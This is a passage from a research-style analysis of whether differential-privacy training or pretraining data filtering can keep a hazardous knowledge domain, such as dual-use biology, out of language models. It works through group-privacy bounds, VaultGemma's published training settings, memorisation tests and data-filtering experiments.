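With the same numbers and a fixed α, that is about 390 times the capacity from differential privacy, again ignoring constants. However, the method has to store d² numbers describing the shape of the error surface, or 10^18 numbers for a billion parameters.

*The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (2024) gives a capacity that doesn't depend on the number of parameters and is at least on the order of n√α, or around ten million documents for the same corpus. But this result applies to deleted records that resemble the rest of the data, and the documents on one hazardous topic are very unlike a random sample of the web.

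These gains depend on keeping information that ordinary training discards. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) studies deletion methods that receive only the trained model and the list of examples to forget. Two datasets can produce the same model but require very different models after the same examples are removed, so these methods cannot always determine which result is right. The paper proves that a model must memorise information about its training data if such methods are to handle arbitrary deletion requests. A developer who wants to be able to delete any domain later may therefore have to build a model that memorises more of its training data than usual, whereas one who can list the domain before training can leave it out and avoid this extra memorisation.

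## Group privacy loss calculated for real training runs

A developer who trains with DP-SGD knows the amount of noise, the sampling rate and the number of steps. The group privacy lemma doesn't use these settings, and a calculation that does can give a much smaller group privacy loss. Google has published the settings for VaultGemma, so we can estimate how many documents on one topic its training noise could hide.

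### Counting group members in each batch

*Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling via Mixture of Gaussians Mechanisms* (Ganesh, 2024) gives an exact method for calculating group privacy loss. It uses the fact that a batch rarely contains the whole group. If each example enters a batch independently with probability q, the number of members of a group of size k in the batch follows a Binomial(k, q) distribution. With k = 9 and q = 0.01, 91.4% of batches contain no member of the group, 8.3% contain one, and 0.3% contain more.

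Clipping limits each gradient to length C, so j members can move the sum of the gradients by at most jC. They reach that limit only if their gradients all point the same way. In that worst case, all the evidence in a training step is a single number, the noisy sum measured along the shared direction. In units of C, its distribution is:

- **Without the group:** a bell curve with standard deviation σ, centred at 0.
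- **With the group:** a mixture of bell curves with the same standard deviation, centred at 0, 1, 2 and so on up to k, and weighted by the binomial probabilities.

Software then computes the distribution of the privacy loss for one step, combines T copies of it for the T training steps, and finds the smallest ε that holds at the chosen δ.

Ganesh shows that no general bound can be lower if the observer sees the model after every step. The proof uses a one-parameter model in which the gradient is always −1 for every group member and 0 for every other example. Each step then produces exactly the mixture above. Someone who sees only the finished model might learn less, but Ganesh conjectures that for models with complicated error surfaces the difference is marginal and may be zero.

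Many developers use batches of a fixed size instead. Each group member that enters such a batch replaces another example, which can change the sum by up to 2C, so the trainer needs about twice the noise for the same guarantee.

### Growth in practice

Ganesh tried the method on a common benchmark, 20 passes over the 50,000 small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset, with T = 2,000, q = 0.01 and δ = 10^−6. The group loss stayed close to k times the loss for one photograph, even when the group loss reached about 50. At the same δ, the loss from the generic lemma grew exponentially over this range.

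At σ = 1, the TensorFlow Privacy software, which relied on the lemma, returned an infinite loss for every group of nine or more. To bound the loss for nine photographs at 50 with δ = 10^−6, the lemma requires a guarantee for one photograph with a δ of about 2 × 10^−29, which is too small for the software to calculate with reliably. Ganesh's method avoids such small numbers and gave a finite loss for nine photographs, close to the straight line.

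Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Noise for Group Privacy in Subsampled Mechanisms*, use the same binomial count but measure the loss with the Rényi divergence. For a group of k records, their bound on the divergence of order α in one step is

τ_k(α) = 1/(α − 1) · ln( Σ_j P(j) · exp(α(α − 1)j²/(2σ²)) ),

where P(j) is the binomial probability that j members are in the batch. The formula is slightly looser than Ganesh's calculation, but a developer can evaluate it directly. The older conversion that they use as a baseline triples the divergence each time the group doubles, and it works only for groups whose size is a power of two. Schuchardt, Stoian and colleagues (2024), in *Unified Mechanism-Specific Amplification by Subsampling and Group Privacy Amplification*, also get tighter group bounds by analysing the particular procedure.

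Jiang and colleagues then trained image classifiers with enough noise to protect groups of 8 to 64 records at ε = 4 and δ = 10^−5. Their models were about as accurate as those trained with the baseline's noise for groups of up to 16 records, and clearly more accurate for groups of 32 or more. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the baseline required so much noise that accuracy fell to about 10%, the same as random guessing among ten classes.

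These savings help, but Jiang and colleagues also calculate a lower limit on the noise, and it still rises in proportion to the size of the group. They conclude that group privacy can seriously damage a model's usefulness, and suggest looking for a weaker definition.

### Where the square root comes from

*Generalizing DP-SGD with Shuffling and Batch Clipping* reports growth with √k because it analyses a different procedure and a more powerful observer. Batch clipping combines the gradients and clips the result once, rather than clipping each gradient separately, so five group members in a batch can shift the clipped result no further than one could. Shuffling divides the data into non-overlapping batches, so each record appears exactly once per pass.

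The members of a small group then fall mostly in separate batches. In each pass, they shift about k batches by one unit each, and every batch has its own noise. As with one document that affects many separate counts, these shifts are perpendicular and combine by the Pythagorean theorem. After E passes, the group's separation in the Gaussian account is μ ≈ √(kE)/σ. With ordinary clipping, the result is about the same if group members rarely share a batch.

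However, this analysis assumes the observer knows which batches contained the group's records. Such an observer can ignore all the other batches, so random sampling gives the group little protection. Ganesh's observer doesn't know which batches contained them and has to search all T steps. One simple method is to add up the noisy sums from every step. The group then contributes kqT on average and the noise has a standard deviation of σ√T, so the separation is kq√T/σ. This grows linearly with k, but it starts much lower than when the observer knows the batches.

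With the CIFAR-10 settings and σ = 1, the square-root formula gives a separation of 4.5 for a single photograph, and the linear one gives 0.45. Both give 45 for 100 photographs, at which point no protection remains. Linear growth therefore gives the smaller loss at every group size where a guarantee would be useful. *Generalizing DP-SGD with Shuffling and Batch Clipping* acknowledges in an opening disclaimer that its guarantees are weaker than existing ones because it assumes a stronger observer than usual.

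### VaultGemma's settings

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in the technical report *VaultGemma*, call their billion-parameter model the largest openly released language model trained with differential privacy from the start. No larger run seems to have appeared since. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) describes VaultGemma as the first billion-parameter language model trained this way, and Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues still used it as their privately pretrained model in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (September 2026).

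Google trained the model on 13 trillion tokens of mostly English web pages, code and scientific articles. Training ran for 100,000 steps on 2,048 chips, with an average of 517,989 sequences in each batch and a noise multiplier of 0.614. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^−10.

The privacy unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 words. Long documents fill several sequences, and short ones can share a sequence. Google also sampled some documents more than once, up to seven times, and the guarantee counts each copy separately. A 5,000-word scientific paper fills about seven sequences, so if the training mixture includes it seven times, it counts as about 49 units. The generic lemma gives no meaningful guarantee for 13 or more sequences, so it may not cover even one long article.

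*VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), Google's announcement of the model, explains the guarantee in terms of facts. The model essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but it can generally supply a fact that occurs in many. The published settings allow a rough estimate of how many sequences count as "many".

### How far a group could move VaultGemma

The estimate assumes the worst case from Ganesh's proof, in which all the gradients in the group are as long as clipping allows and point in the same direction throughout training.

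1. **Sequences.** Dividing 13 trillion tokens by 1,024 gives about 1.27 × 10^10 sequences.
2. **Sampling rate.** With 517,989 sequences in an average batch, q is about 4.1 × 10^−5.
3. **Signal.** Over 100,000 steps, each sequence enters a batch about 4.1 times, so k sequences push the model by a total of about 4.1k, in units of C.
4. **Noise.** Each step adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.614 in that direction. Over 100,000 independent steps, this builds up to 0.614 × √100,000, or about 194.
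5. **Separation.** The group therefore shifts the total by 4.1k/194, or about 0.021k standard deviations of the noise.

The last column of the table applies this to the exam on growing a pathogen, assuming that the result depends only on how far training has moved the model in the shared direction. One in a thousand models trained without the group passes this exam.

| Sequences in the group | Shift, in standard deviations of the noise | Highest pass rate |
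|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.11% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 2.1 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 21 | almost 100% |

Ten sequences are almost undetectable here, although the lemma gives no useful bound for them. Their few appearances are scattered over 100,000 steps, so the noise masks their effect.

A sequence can have ε = 2 while shifting the total by only 0.02 standard deviations because, at so small a δ, ε describes extremely unlucky runs. Suppose that in one step the noisy sum lands about 5C out in the direction of a particular sequence's gradient. That value is about 157,000 times as likely if the sequence is in the batch as if it isn't. But the sequence is in only one batch in 24,500, so the value is about 157,000/24,500 + 1 = 7.4 times as likely, or about e², when the sequence is in the training data as when it isn't. A value that extreme turns up roughly once in ten billion training runs.

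Adding up such events gives a loss of about 1.7 for one sequence at Google's δ. This is slightly below the reported limit of 2, so the estimated number of sequences is probably about right. The same rough method gives about 7 for ten sequences. Because VaultGemma samples each sequence so rarely, its group loss grows more slowly at first than the straight line Ganesh found for CIFAR-10.

### How much the estimate depends on its assumptions

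Assuming that all gradients point the same way overstates a real group's influence. Two papers on the same bacterium share some content, but they differ in wording, layout and most of their details, which all affect their gradients. If only a tenth of each gradient lay along the shared direction, the group would need ten times as many sequences to produce the same shift in that direction. If the gradients were all perpendicular to one another, 10,000 sequences would produce a total shift of about 2 standard deviations instead of 210. The true figure for a domain lies between these extremes, and nobody seems to have measured it for VaultGemma.

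Other assumptions understate the group's influence. The estimate adds up the steps with equal weight, which is appropriate when the observer has only the finished model and training used equal step sizes. An observer with all 100,000 intermediate models could give more weight to the steps where the noisy sum is shifted in the group's direction. For ten sequences, this roughly doubles the separation, to almost 0.5, and raises the highest pass rate to about 0.4%. If Ganesh's conjecture is right, some finished models could reveal nearly as much as the full set of intermediate models.

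The estimate also assumes that the 13 trillion tokens include repeated documents. If they don't, there are more sequences and each one appears less often.

With a shift of 21 standard deviations, even this finer calculation gives no useful limit on what the model can learn from the group. Only testing can show whether VaultGemma can answer questions on the subject.

### Protecting 10,000 sequences

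The same calculation can give the noise needed for a target privacy loss. For a single bell curve, a loss of 2 at δ = 1.1 × 10^−10 corresponds to a separation of about 0.33. A group of 10,000 aligned sequences has a separation of 210 in VaultGemma's training run, so reaching that loss would take about 640 times as much noise, raising the noise multiplier from 0.614 to about 390.

Developers usually compensate for extra noise with larger batches, because the trainer divides the noise by the batch size. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, call the result of that division the noise-batch ratio. If r is this ratio and N is the number of sequences in the corpus, the separation for a group is

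μ = k√T/(N·r).

The batch size cancels out because doubling it halves the effect of the noise but also doubles the number of group members in the batch, so the trainer has to double the noise to compensate. For a group of 10,000, r has to rise from 1.2 × 10^−6 to about 7.5 × 10^−4 whatever the batch size. Larger batches do help when the group is a single sequence and the noise multiplier is as small as VaultGemma's, though with diminishing returns.

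Training adds noise to every parameter, not only along the direction the group shares. In a model with a billion parameters, the noise at each step has a total length of about r × √(10^9). For VaultGemma, this is about 4% of the maximum length of the average clipped gradient. With 640 times the noise, it would be 24 times that maximum.

Cutting the number of training steps a hundredfold reduces the noise only tenfold and leaves the model much less time to learn. The developer could keep r unchanged by using more data, but the corpus would have to grow 640-fold, to more than 8,000 trillion tokens.

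### What the noise would cost

To measure how such noise affects language models, McKenna and colleagues trained versions of BERT, a model that fills in masked words, at sizes from 4.5 million to 778 million parameters. They used 18 noise-batch ratios and also trained without noise. From the results, they built a method for estimating a model's prediction error from its size, the number of training steps and the noise-batch ratio. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues used a refined version of this method to plan VaultGemma, whose final error came within 1% of the estimate.

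Private training calls for small models and a lot of text. The usual advice for non-private training is about 20 tokens per parameter. McKenna and colleagues find that for private training with ε between 1 and 10, the best ratio is typically between 1,000 and 100,000 tokens per parameter. VaultGemma processed about 53,000 tokens per parameter, counting repeated passes over the data.

Extra computing power also stops helping at a point that depends on ε and the amount of data. McKenna and colleagues measure the amount of data by the number of individuals who contributed it, regardless of how many examples each supplied. If a developer divides a corpus into domains and protects each as one unit, the amount of data is therefore measured by the number of domains. VaultGemma's corpus would provide only 1.27 million units of 10,000 sequences each.

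The table gives their estimates of the lowest error a model can reach before more computing power stops helping. The second column converts the number of units into the size of each unit in a corpus as large as VaultGemma's.

| Privacy units | Sequences per unit | Error at ε = 1 | Error at ε = 4 | Best model size at ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 13 | 1.36 | 1.23 | 330 million parameters |
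| 100 million | 127 | 2.26 | 1.66 | 330 million |
| 10 million | 1,270 | 3.73 | 2.81 | 49 million |
| 1 million | 12,700 | 5.89 | 4.62 | 19 million |
| 100,000 | 127,000 | 7.28 | 6.65 | 4.6 million |

The error is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. In the top row, a typical probability is 26% to 29%. With a million units it is between 0.3% and 1%, and a budget of ε = 2 would give a probability between those two figures. Protecting 13 sequences at a time increases the error only slightly in a corpus of this size, but protecting 10,000, which is less than a millionth of the corpus, leaves a model that has learned very little about language.

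More computing would not help. At ε = 4 and a million units, improvement stops at about 9 × 10^18 arithmetic operations. VaultGemma's training took about 3 × 10^23 operations by the formula McKenna and colleagues use, which is 36,000 times as many.

These figures are rough for a model like VaultGemma. They come from BERT models at δ = 10^−8, which predict masked tokens, while VaultGemma predicts the next token, so its errors are not directly comparable with those in the table. McKenna and colleagues also trained with batches of 1,024 and assumed that larger batches with the same noise-batch ratio would give the same error. When they checked, smaller batches sometimes did better, for reasons they could not explain. Still, the error rises so steeply as the number of units falls from 100 million to one million that correcting for these differences is unlikely to make a guarantee for 10,000 sequences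 practical.

McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-parameter model well would take data from about a billion individuals, even with a generous ε of about 10. If each individual were instead a domain of 10,000 sequences, the corpus would need about 10,000 trillion tokens, nearly 800 times the size of VaultGemma's.

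## Tests of language models trained with differential privacy

Once a topic fills a thousand or more of VaultGemma's training sequences, the privacy calculations put no useful limit on what the model can learn about it, so only tests can show what it did learn. Most of the available tests involve VaultGemma itself, because it is the only public language model pretrained with DP-SGD, according to Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026), in *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*

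### What VaultGemma knows

The technical report *VaultGemma* compares its model with two others trained without differential privacy. Gemma 3 1B is a Google model of the same size, but its design is newer than the Gemma 2 architecture that VaultGemma uses. GPT-2 1.5B is a somewhat larger model from 2019. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly and the percentage expected from random guessing.

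| Test | Guessing | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia, no options given) | about 0 | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 25 | 26.45 | 38.31 | 39.78 |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 25 | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending) | 25 | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 50 | 68.00 | 77.37 | 70.51 |
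| SocialIQA (social situations) | 33 | 46.16 | 49.28 | not given |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) | 50 | 62.04 | 68.75 | 61.80 |

TriviaQA is the most direct test of factual knowledge here. VaultGemma answers about one question in nine correctly, compared with two in five for Gemma 3 and one in 17 for GPT-2, so its score is 28% of Gemma 3's. VaultGemma's margin over guessing is about two-thirds of Gemma 3's on PIQA and about four-fifths on SocialIQA, but it barely beats guessing on the harder science questions in ARC-Challenge. VaultGemma generally falls further behind on tests that require more specific facts, though it also does badly on HellaSwag, which requires few. GPT-2's ARC-Challenge score looks odd because it is higher than Gemma 3's, while GPT-2 scores 20 points lower than Gemma 3 on the easier questions.

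These scores show that a model trained with a privacy loss of 2 per sequence can still learn a lot of factual knowledge, since VaultGemma's 11% on TriviaQA is too high to come from guessing. They don't show how much knowledge the noise removed, because Gemma 3 also differs from VaultGemma in its generation, its training recipe and the computing power used to train it. Measuring that would require an otherwise identical model trained on the same sequences for the same number of steps without clipping or noise, and Google has not published one.

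Ramesh and colleagues make a closer comparison by including Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same data mixture as VaultGemma but has twice as many parameters. They gave each model the title of a Wikipedia article and had it write the article. A separate model then split the text into individual claims and checked each one against the real article. The table gives the average percentage of claims that the real article supported.

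| Topics | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 articles on AI | 43.2 | 49.4 | 51.9 | 27.7 |
| 231 articles on science | 39.5 | 50.3 | 50.4 | 39.1 |
| 250 random older articles | 22.0 | 28.7 | 26.6 | 17.6 |

VaultGemma's scores are 77% to 87% of Gemma 2's, a much smaller loss than on TriviaQA. This may be partly because a vague but true claim counts as much as a precise one. Wikipedia's editors created the science articles after 2020, so GPT-2 cannot have been trained on them and VaultGemma probably was, yet the two models score almost the same on them.

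The TriviaQA score is consistent with Google's statement, in its announcement *VaultGemma*, that the model can generally supply a fact if many training sequences contain information relevant to it. This wording includes sequences that never state the fact outright. The announcement gives no number for "many" and reports no experiment that varies it.

### Reciting training text

Google also tested whether VaultGemma would reproduce its training data. The researchers sampled about a million passages evenly across the sources, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, and compared its continuation with the next 50. They counted a passage as exactly memorised if the two matched, and as approximately memorised if they differed by up to 10%. VaultGemma reproduced none of the passages, even approximately. This implies, with 95% confidence, that it would reproduce fewer than about 3 in a million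 passages sampled this way. Every Gemma model trained without differential privacy reproduced some passages in the same kind of test.

Diwan, Wang and Alabi (*Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, 2026) chose 14,460 passages that a model would be more likely to memorise. Each is 100 tokens long and comes from the Pile, a large public collection of text. Each passage occurs there at least five times, and its first half always has the same continuation. None has an ending that just repeats itself or copies from the first half.

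| Model | Exact match | Match within 10% | Exact match in any of five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% | 13.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% | not given |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% | 21.2% | not given |

When prompted for 75 tokens instead of 50, VaultGemma still reproduced 4.3% of the passages exactly. One of its completions was the second half of a hash, a random-looking string that programmers use to check a file. A model can't work out such a string from general knowledge, so VaultGemma must have learned it from its training data.

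Both results are consistent with the guarantee, which covers one sequence at a time. Diwan and colleagues point out that a random sample probably consists mostly of passages that occur once, which the guarantee protects. The guarantee is much weaker for text with many copies.

Five copies would not explain the result, though. If a passage were in exactly five of VaultGemma's sequences, the group privacy lemma would limit the chance of reproducing an otherwise unguessable ending to about 4 in 10 million. VaultGemma reproduced about 1,100 of the 14,460 passages, so many of those must have either been in far more than five sequences or had guessable endings. The finer estimate based on VaultGemma's noise suggests that reproducing an unguessable ending would take hundreds of copies. Standard pieces of code and legal text could plausibly have that many, since they appear on huge numbers of web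 pages.

Nobody outside Google can check this, because the training data is not public. Google's model card describes it only by category, as web documents, code and mathematics. The count of five comes from the Pile, and VaultGemma's training data could contain anywhere from no copies to many thousands. A random sample includes repeated text in proportion to its number of copies, so Google's million passages should have included some of the heavily copied text that VaultGemma can reproduce. Filtering the training data, or differences in how the two teams chose passages, might explain why none appeared.

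The other problem is that models can complete text that was not in their training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch and collected the passages that each could complete word for word. They deleted every exact copy of those passages from the data and trained again. The new models still completed about 40% of the passages. Some of these had near-duplicates in the data, some survived as shorter fragments, and others followed a simple pattern such as counting. A stricter filter that also removed partial matches reduced the figure to about 1%.

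Some of VaultGemma's 7.6% and Gemma 2's 10.9% is therefore probably prediction rather than memory. On the raw figures, VaultGemma reproduces 30% less than Gemma 2. If both models could have guessed, say, 5% of the endings anyway, the figures for memorised text would be 2.6% and 5.9%, a reduction of more than half. However, Gemma 2 2B is twice the size of VaultGemma, and larger models generally memorise more, which accounts for some of the difference. Llama 3.2 1B is about the same size as VaultGemma but had different training data.

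Neither test measures knowledge of a subject. A model trained on a thousand differently worded papers about growing a bacterium could learn how to do it without being able to recite a sentence from any of them.

### How often a fact must appear

A more controlled test plants information in the training data and varies the number of copies. Researchers have mostly done this in fine-tuning, where an existing model is trained further on a smaller dataset. *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (2021) planted random phrases 1, 10 or 100 times and reported that private fine-tuning prevented the model from memorising them. *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) did the same with invented phone numbers and addresses. Models fine-tuned without differential privacy leaked the details that appeared 10 or 100 times, and the private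 models leaked none.

Even at ε = 1, the group privacy lemma gives no meaningful bound for 100 copies, so these experiments show that noise can hide far more than the lemma guarantees.

Ramesh and colleagues got a similar result with real subject matter. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a model whose training data ends in 2020, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including the 124 on AI. Most of the AI articles cover products that did not exist in 2020. The researchers chose overlapping articles so that a private model could in principle learn about a product from several of them. Before fine-tuning, 32.9% of the model's claims about these topics were correct. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 37.7%. Private fine-tuning gave 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8, so the model learned nothing measurable at the stricter setting.

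The private models still wrote articles about things they had not learned. Given the title "AlphaEvolve", the name of an AI system from Google DeepMind, they described a shooter video game. The model fine-tuned without differential privacy was also wrong and described a tool for generating molecular structures.

The same researchers then tested the effect of frequency directly, using invented facts such as "the capital of zephyria is mordath". They wrote 30 of these, five for each of six frequencies between 1 and 60 copies per pass over the data, and trained GPT-2 for 15 passes. They counted a fact as learned if the model gave the right answer a probability of at least one half. Without noise, a pretrained GPT-2 learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 1,311, the paper gives the number of copies needed per pass as 30 in one place and 7 in another. At ε = 30 the model needed 60 copies,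 and at ε = 13 or below it learned nothing. A GPT-2 that started from random parameters needed 30 copies at ε = 1,311 and learned nothing at any lower ε tested.

This is the closest thing to a measurement of how many documents a private model needs, but the numbers don't apply to VaultGemma. The dataset had 580 short sentences, and each batch held 64. At the strictest setting, the noise-batch ratio was 1/64, about 13,000 times VaultGemma's. In a model with 100 million parameters, roughly the size of the smallest GPT-2, that ratio makes the noise at each step about 150 times as long as the longest possible average gradient. VaultGemma's noise is 4% as long as its longest possible average gradient.

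The guarantee was too weak to stop GPT-2 from learning the 60 copies. By the same calculation as for VaultGemma, they shift the total by about 77 standard deviations of the noise in their shared direction, so an ideal observer could detect them every time. GPT-2 most likely failed to learn them because so much noise in every other direction disrupted the whole model. A developer who relied on this disruption to keep out a hazardous topic would probably lose everything else the model was supposed to learn from the same data.

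### Whether rare material suffers most

With less noise, a model can learn common material and still miss what is rare. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) showed this with handwritten digits in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*. They cut the training images of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500 and left the other digits unchanged. Without differential privacy, the model recognised 99% of 2s and 97% of 8s. With differential privacy at ε = 6.23, it recognised 98% of 2s but only 77% of 8s.

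They trace the gap to both parts of DP-SGD, clipping and noise. A batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s, so the model depended heavily on each one. The model was also bad at 8s to begin with, so their gradients were long, averaging 12 at the start of training compared with less than 3 for common digits. Clipping therefore shortened them much more. Clipping without noise reduced accuracy on 8s only to 93%, so most of the loss appeared when they combined the two.

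In one experiment, a language model trained with differential privacy to predict the next word in Reddit posts used a smaller vocabulary than an ordinary model and favoured the most popular words. Its overall accuracy fell only slightly because popular words account for most correct predictions, so a model could lose a specialist subject with little change in its average score.

A later paper, *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020), reports one test in which accuracy fell by 7 percentage points for well-represented classes and by 68 for an under-represented one. But on two other datasets, Adult and Dutch, the smaller group did not always lose more accuracy. The paper suggests that the result also depends on the model and on how complex each group's data is. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's earlier results hint at this too, since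 their private model did well on photographs of reptiles, which were fairly rare in the data.

Some of the apparent unfairness may come from private models being less accurate overall. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023) raises this possibility for a private model with 81% accuracy and an ordinary one with 93%, and argues for comparing models of similar accuracy.

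*Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* looks at unusual examples instead of small classes. It ranks test images by how much each one adds to the variety within its class. Ordinary models were about equally accurate on typical and unusual images, but private models at ε = 8 did much worse on the unusual ones. In the paper's theory, a model recognises typical images by features shared by the whole class, which survive the noise added in private training if they are strong enough. It recognises unusual images by memorising finer patterns, which the noise disrupts more easily.

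For a hazardous domain, these results suggest that private training would weaken a small specialist topic before a large one, but they don't show that it would eliminate either. The 500 images of the digit 8 were still enough for 77% accuracy, compared with 10% for random guessing. VaultGemma's low trivia score may also reflect the loss of rare facts, but Google doesn't break the score down by how often each fact appears in the training data.

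### The missing test of hazardous knowledge

The standard public test of hazardous knowledge is *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity meant to stand in for more dangerous ones. The paper reports that two models scored about the same on the public questions as on 122 biosecurity questions withheld as too sensitive. Nobody seems to have published a score on this benchmark, or any similar test, for a model trained with differential privacy.

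Running the test on VaultGemma would be easy but not very informative. The model barely beats guessing on the harder school science questions, so it would probably do little better on expert ones. A score near 25% could mean that the noise hid the domain or that a model this weak can't answer such questions.

A useful experiment would hold ε fixed, vary the number of documents on a topic, and measure what the model learns.

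1. **Invent a topic.** A fictional microbe with its own growth conditions and laboratory methods would work. No other document could give hints about it, and the researchers could safely publish everything.
2. **Write the documents.** The researchers produce 10,000 of them in varied wording, some as papers and others as lecture notes or forum posts. A second set of exact copies would show how much the variety matters.
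3. **Train with different amounts.** One model gets none of the documents, and others get 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000. The size of the corpus and the ε per sequence stay the same.
4. **Train twins without privacy.** Each one uses the same data, model size and number of steps.
5. **Test all the models.** The questions should include some that require combining several documents, and the researchers should also test harmless subjects to see what the noise costs.

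The tests should use more than one format. When Tenorio and colleagues compared the probabilities that models assigned to whole sentences, VaultGemma favoured stereotyped sentences less than ordinary models did. This difference did not appear consistently in generated text or answers to questions. A model trained with differential privacy might likewise score poorly on multiple-choice questions but still produce usable instructions, or the reverse.

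Training so many models would be expensive, but one training run with differential privacy could include many invented topics, each with a different number of documents. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) combines several pretraining experiments in a single run, but without differential privacy.

With VaultGemma's settings, a model would probably need more sequences to start learning a topic than the worst-case estimate of 100 to 1,000, and the experiment would show how many more. Suppose the ordinary models learned the topic from 20 documents and the private ones needed 2,000. Private training would then prevent a model from learning topics with between 20 and 2,000 documents, including harmless ones, but the model would still learn a hazardous domain with 10,000 documents.

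## Experiments that leave a domain out of training

Nobody seems to have run that experiment with invented topics, but several groups have trained language models on data with a real topic removed. Deleting a domain before training amounts to a domain budget of zero, so these models show roughly the most that a perfect domain guarantee could deliver. The match is approximate because every filter misses some hazardous documents and deletes some harmless ones.

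### Leaving out dual-use biology

Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch for *Deep Ignorance*. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion more in a final phase that added scientific papers and instruction data. Their filter for the training data had two stages.

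1. **Keywords.** A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers on dual-use biology. The team kept 6,178 terms that were much more common in those papers than in general biology, and flagged any document that contained at least two. This flagged 8.42% of the web documents.
2. **Classifier.** A smaller model, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, scored each flagged document. The team deleted those that scored above a threshold and kept the rest.

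The team also tried deleting everything that the keywords flagged. Even the most compute-intensive version of the filter added less than 1% to the compute used for training. The training runs on filtered data repeated a little of the remaining text so that all the models trained on the same number of tokens.

To measure hazardous knowledge, the team used the biology questions from the WMDP benchmark, but these can be easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The team removed 405 of the 1,273 questions because three language models all answered them correctly without seeing the question text. In a second version of the test, the prompt omits the options, and the model's answer is the option to which it gives the highest probability, adjusted for length. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions. The table also includes three tests of general ability. MMLU covers 57 academic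 and professional subjects, PIQA covers everyday physical tasks, and LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage.

| Filter | Hazardous biology, options shown | Hazardous biology, no options | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 76.4 | 47.1 |
| Keywords only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 75.7 | 47.3 |
| Keywords for web text, both stages for the final phase | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 76.9 | 54.1 |
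| Both stages throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 78.4 | 51.8 |

The filtered models do about as well as guessing when questions come without answer options, but with options they keep 50% to 58% of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing. The team suspects that some of this margin comes from general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. When they trained filtered models on deliberately false documents about the same subjects in another experiment, scores often went up. False documents shouldn't teach correct answers, so familiarity with the vocabulary probably helps a model guess.

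General ability hardly changed. The largest loss in the table is 1.7 points on MMLU, when the team deleted everything that the keywords flagged.

The unfiltered model was weak, though. The team stopped training it once it scored about 50% on the full set of public questions, so there was little hazardous knowledge for the filter to prevent. A stronger model might learn more from whatever the filter left in the training data.

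The filtered models also behaved as closure under post-processing would predict. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not raise their scores on hazardous knowledge, but it quickly undid a safeguard that the team had added to another model after training.

### How many documents the domain contains

The web text consisted of 409,935,485 documents, so the 8.42% flagged by the keywords comes to about 34.5 million. Many of those are harmless. The team also built a narrower filter, which deleted only the documents that the classifier considered more likely than not to be hazardous. It removed 0.94% of the web text, or about 3.9 million documents. (They released a model trained with this filter but did not include it in their main tests.)

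The classifier's training data gives a second estimate. A large language model labeled about 75,000 of the web documents that the keywords had flagged, and it classified 8,538 of them (11.4%) as hazardous. If that sample is typical, the 34.5 million flagged documents again include about 3.9 million hazardous ones. The two estimates aren't independent, because the classifier was trained partly on these labels, but they suggest that the domain makes up about 1% of the corpus.

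Most of those documents would not help anyone make a weapon. The benchmark's designers chose subjects that are close to the dangerous material but fairly harmless, and documents with real instructions must be far rarer. The expert-selected collection behind the keyword list has only 24,453 papers, though it was not meant to be complete. The count also depends on what a developer considers dangerous, and as Rando and colleagues note, similar or identical content can appear in many parts of a training set.

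This domain has 3.9 million documents, compared with 10,000 in most of the earlier examples. Keeping the privacy loss of any group that size within 0.1 would require ε = 0.000000026 per document. The whole corpus of 410 million documents contains about 106 groups that large, so its total privacy loss would be at most 10.6. With δ = 0, a model could learn at most 15 bits from the whole corpus. The argument that nothing is left to learn is therefore nearly right for a guarantee that covers every domain this large, though it fails for a corpus of 10,000 small domains.

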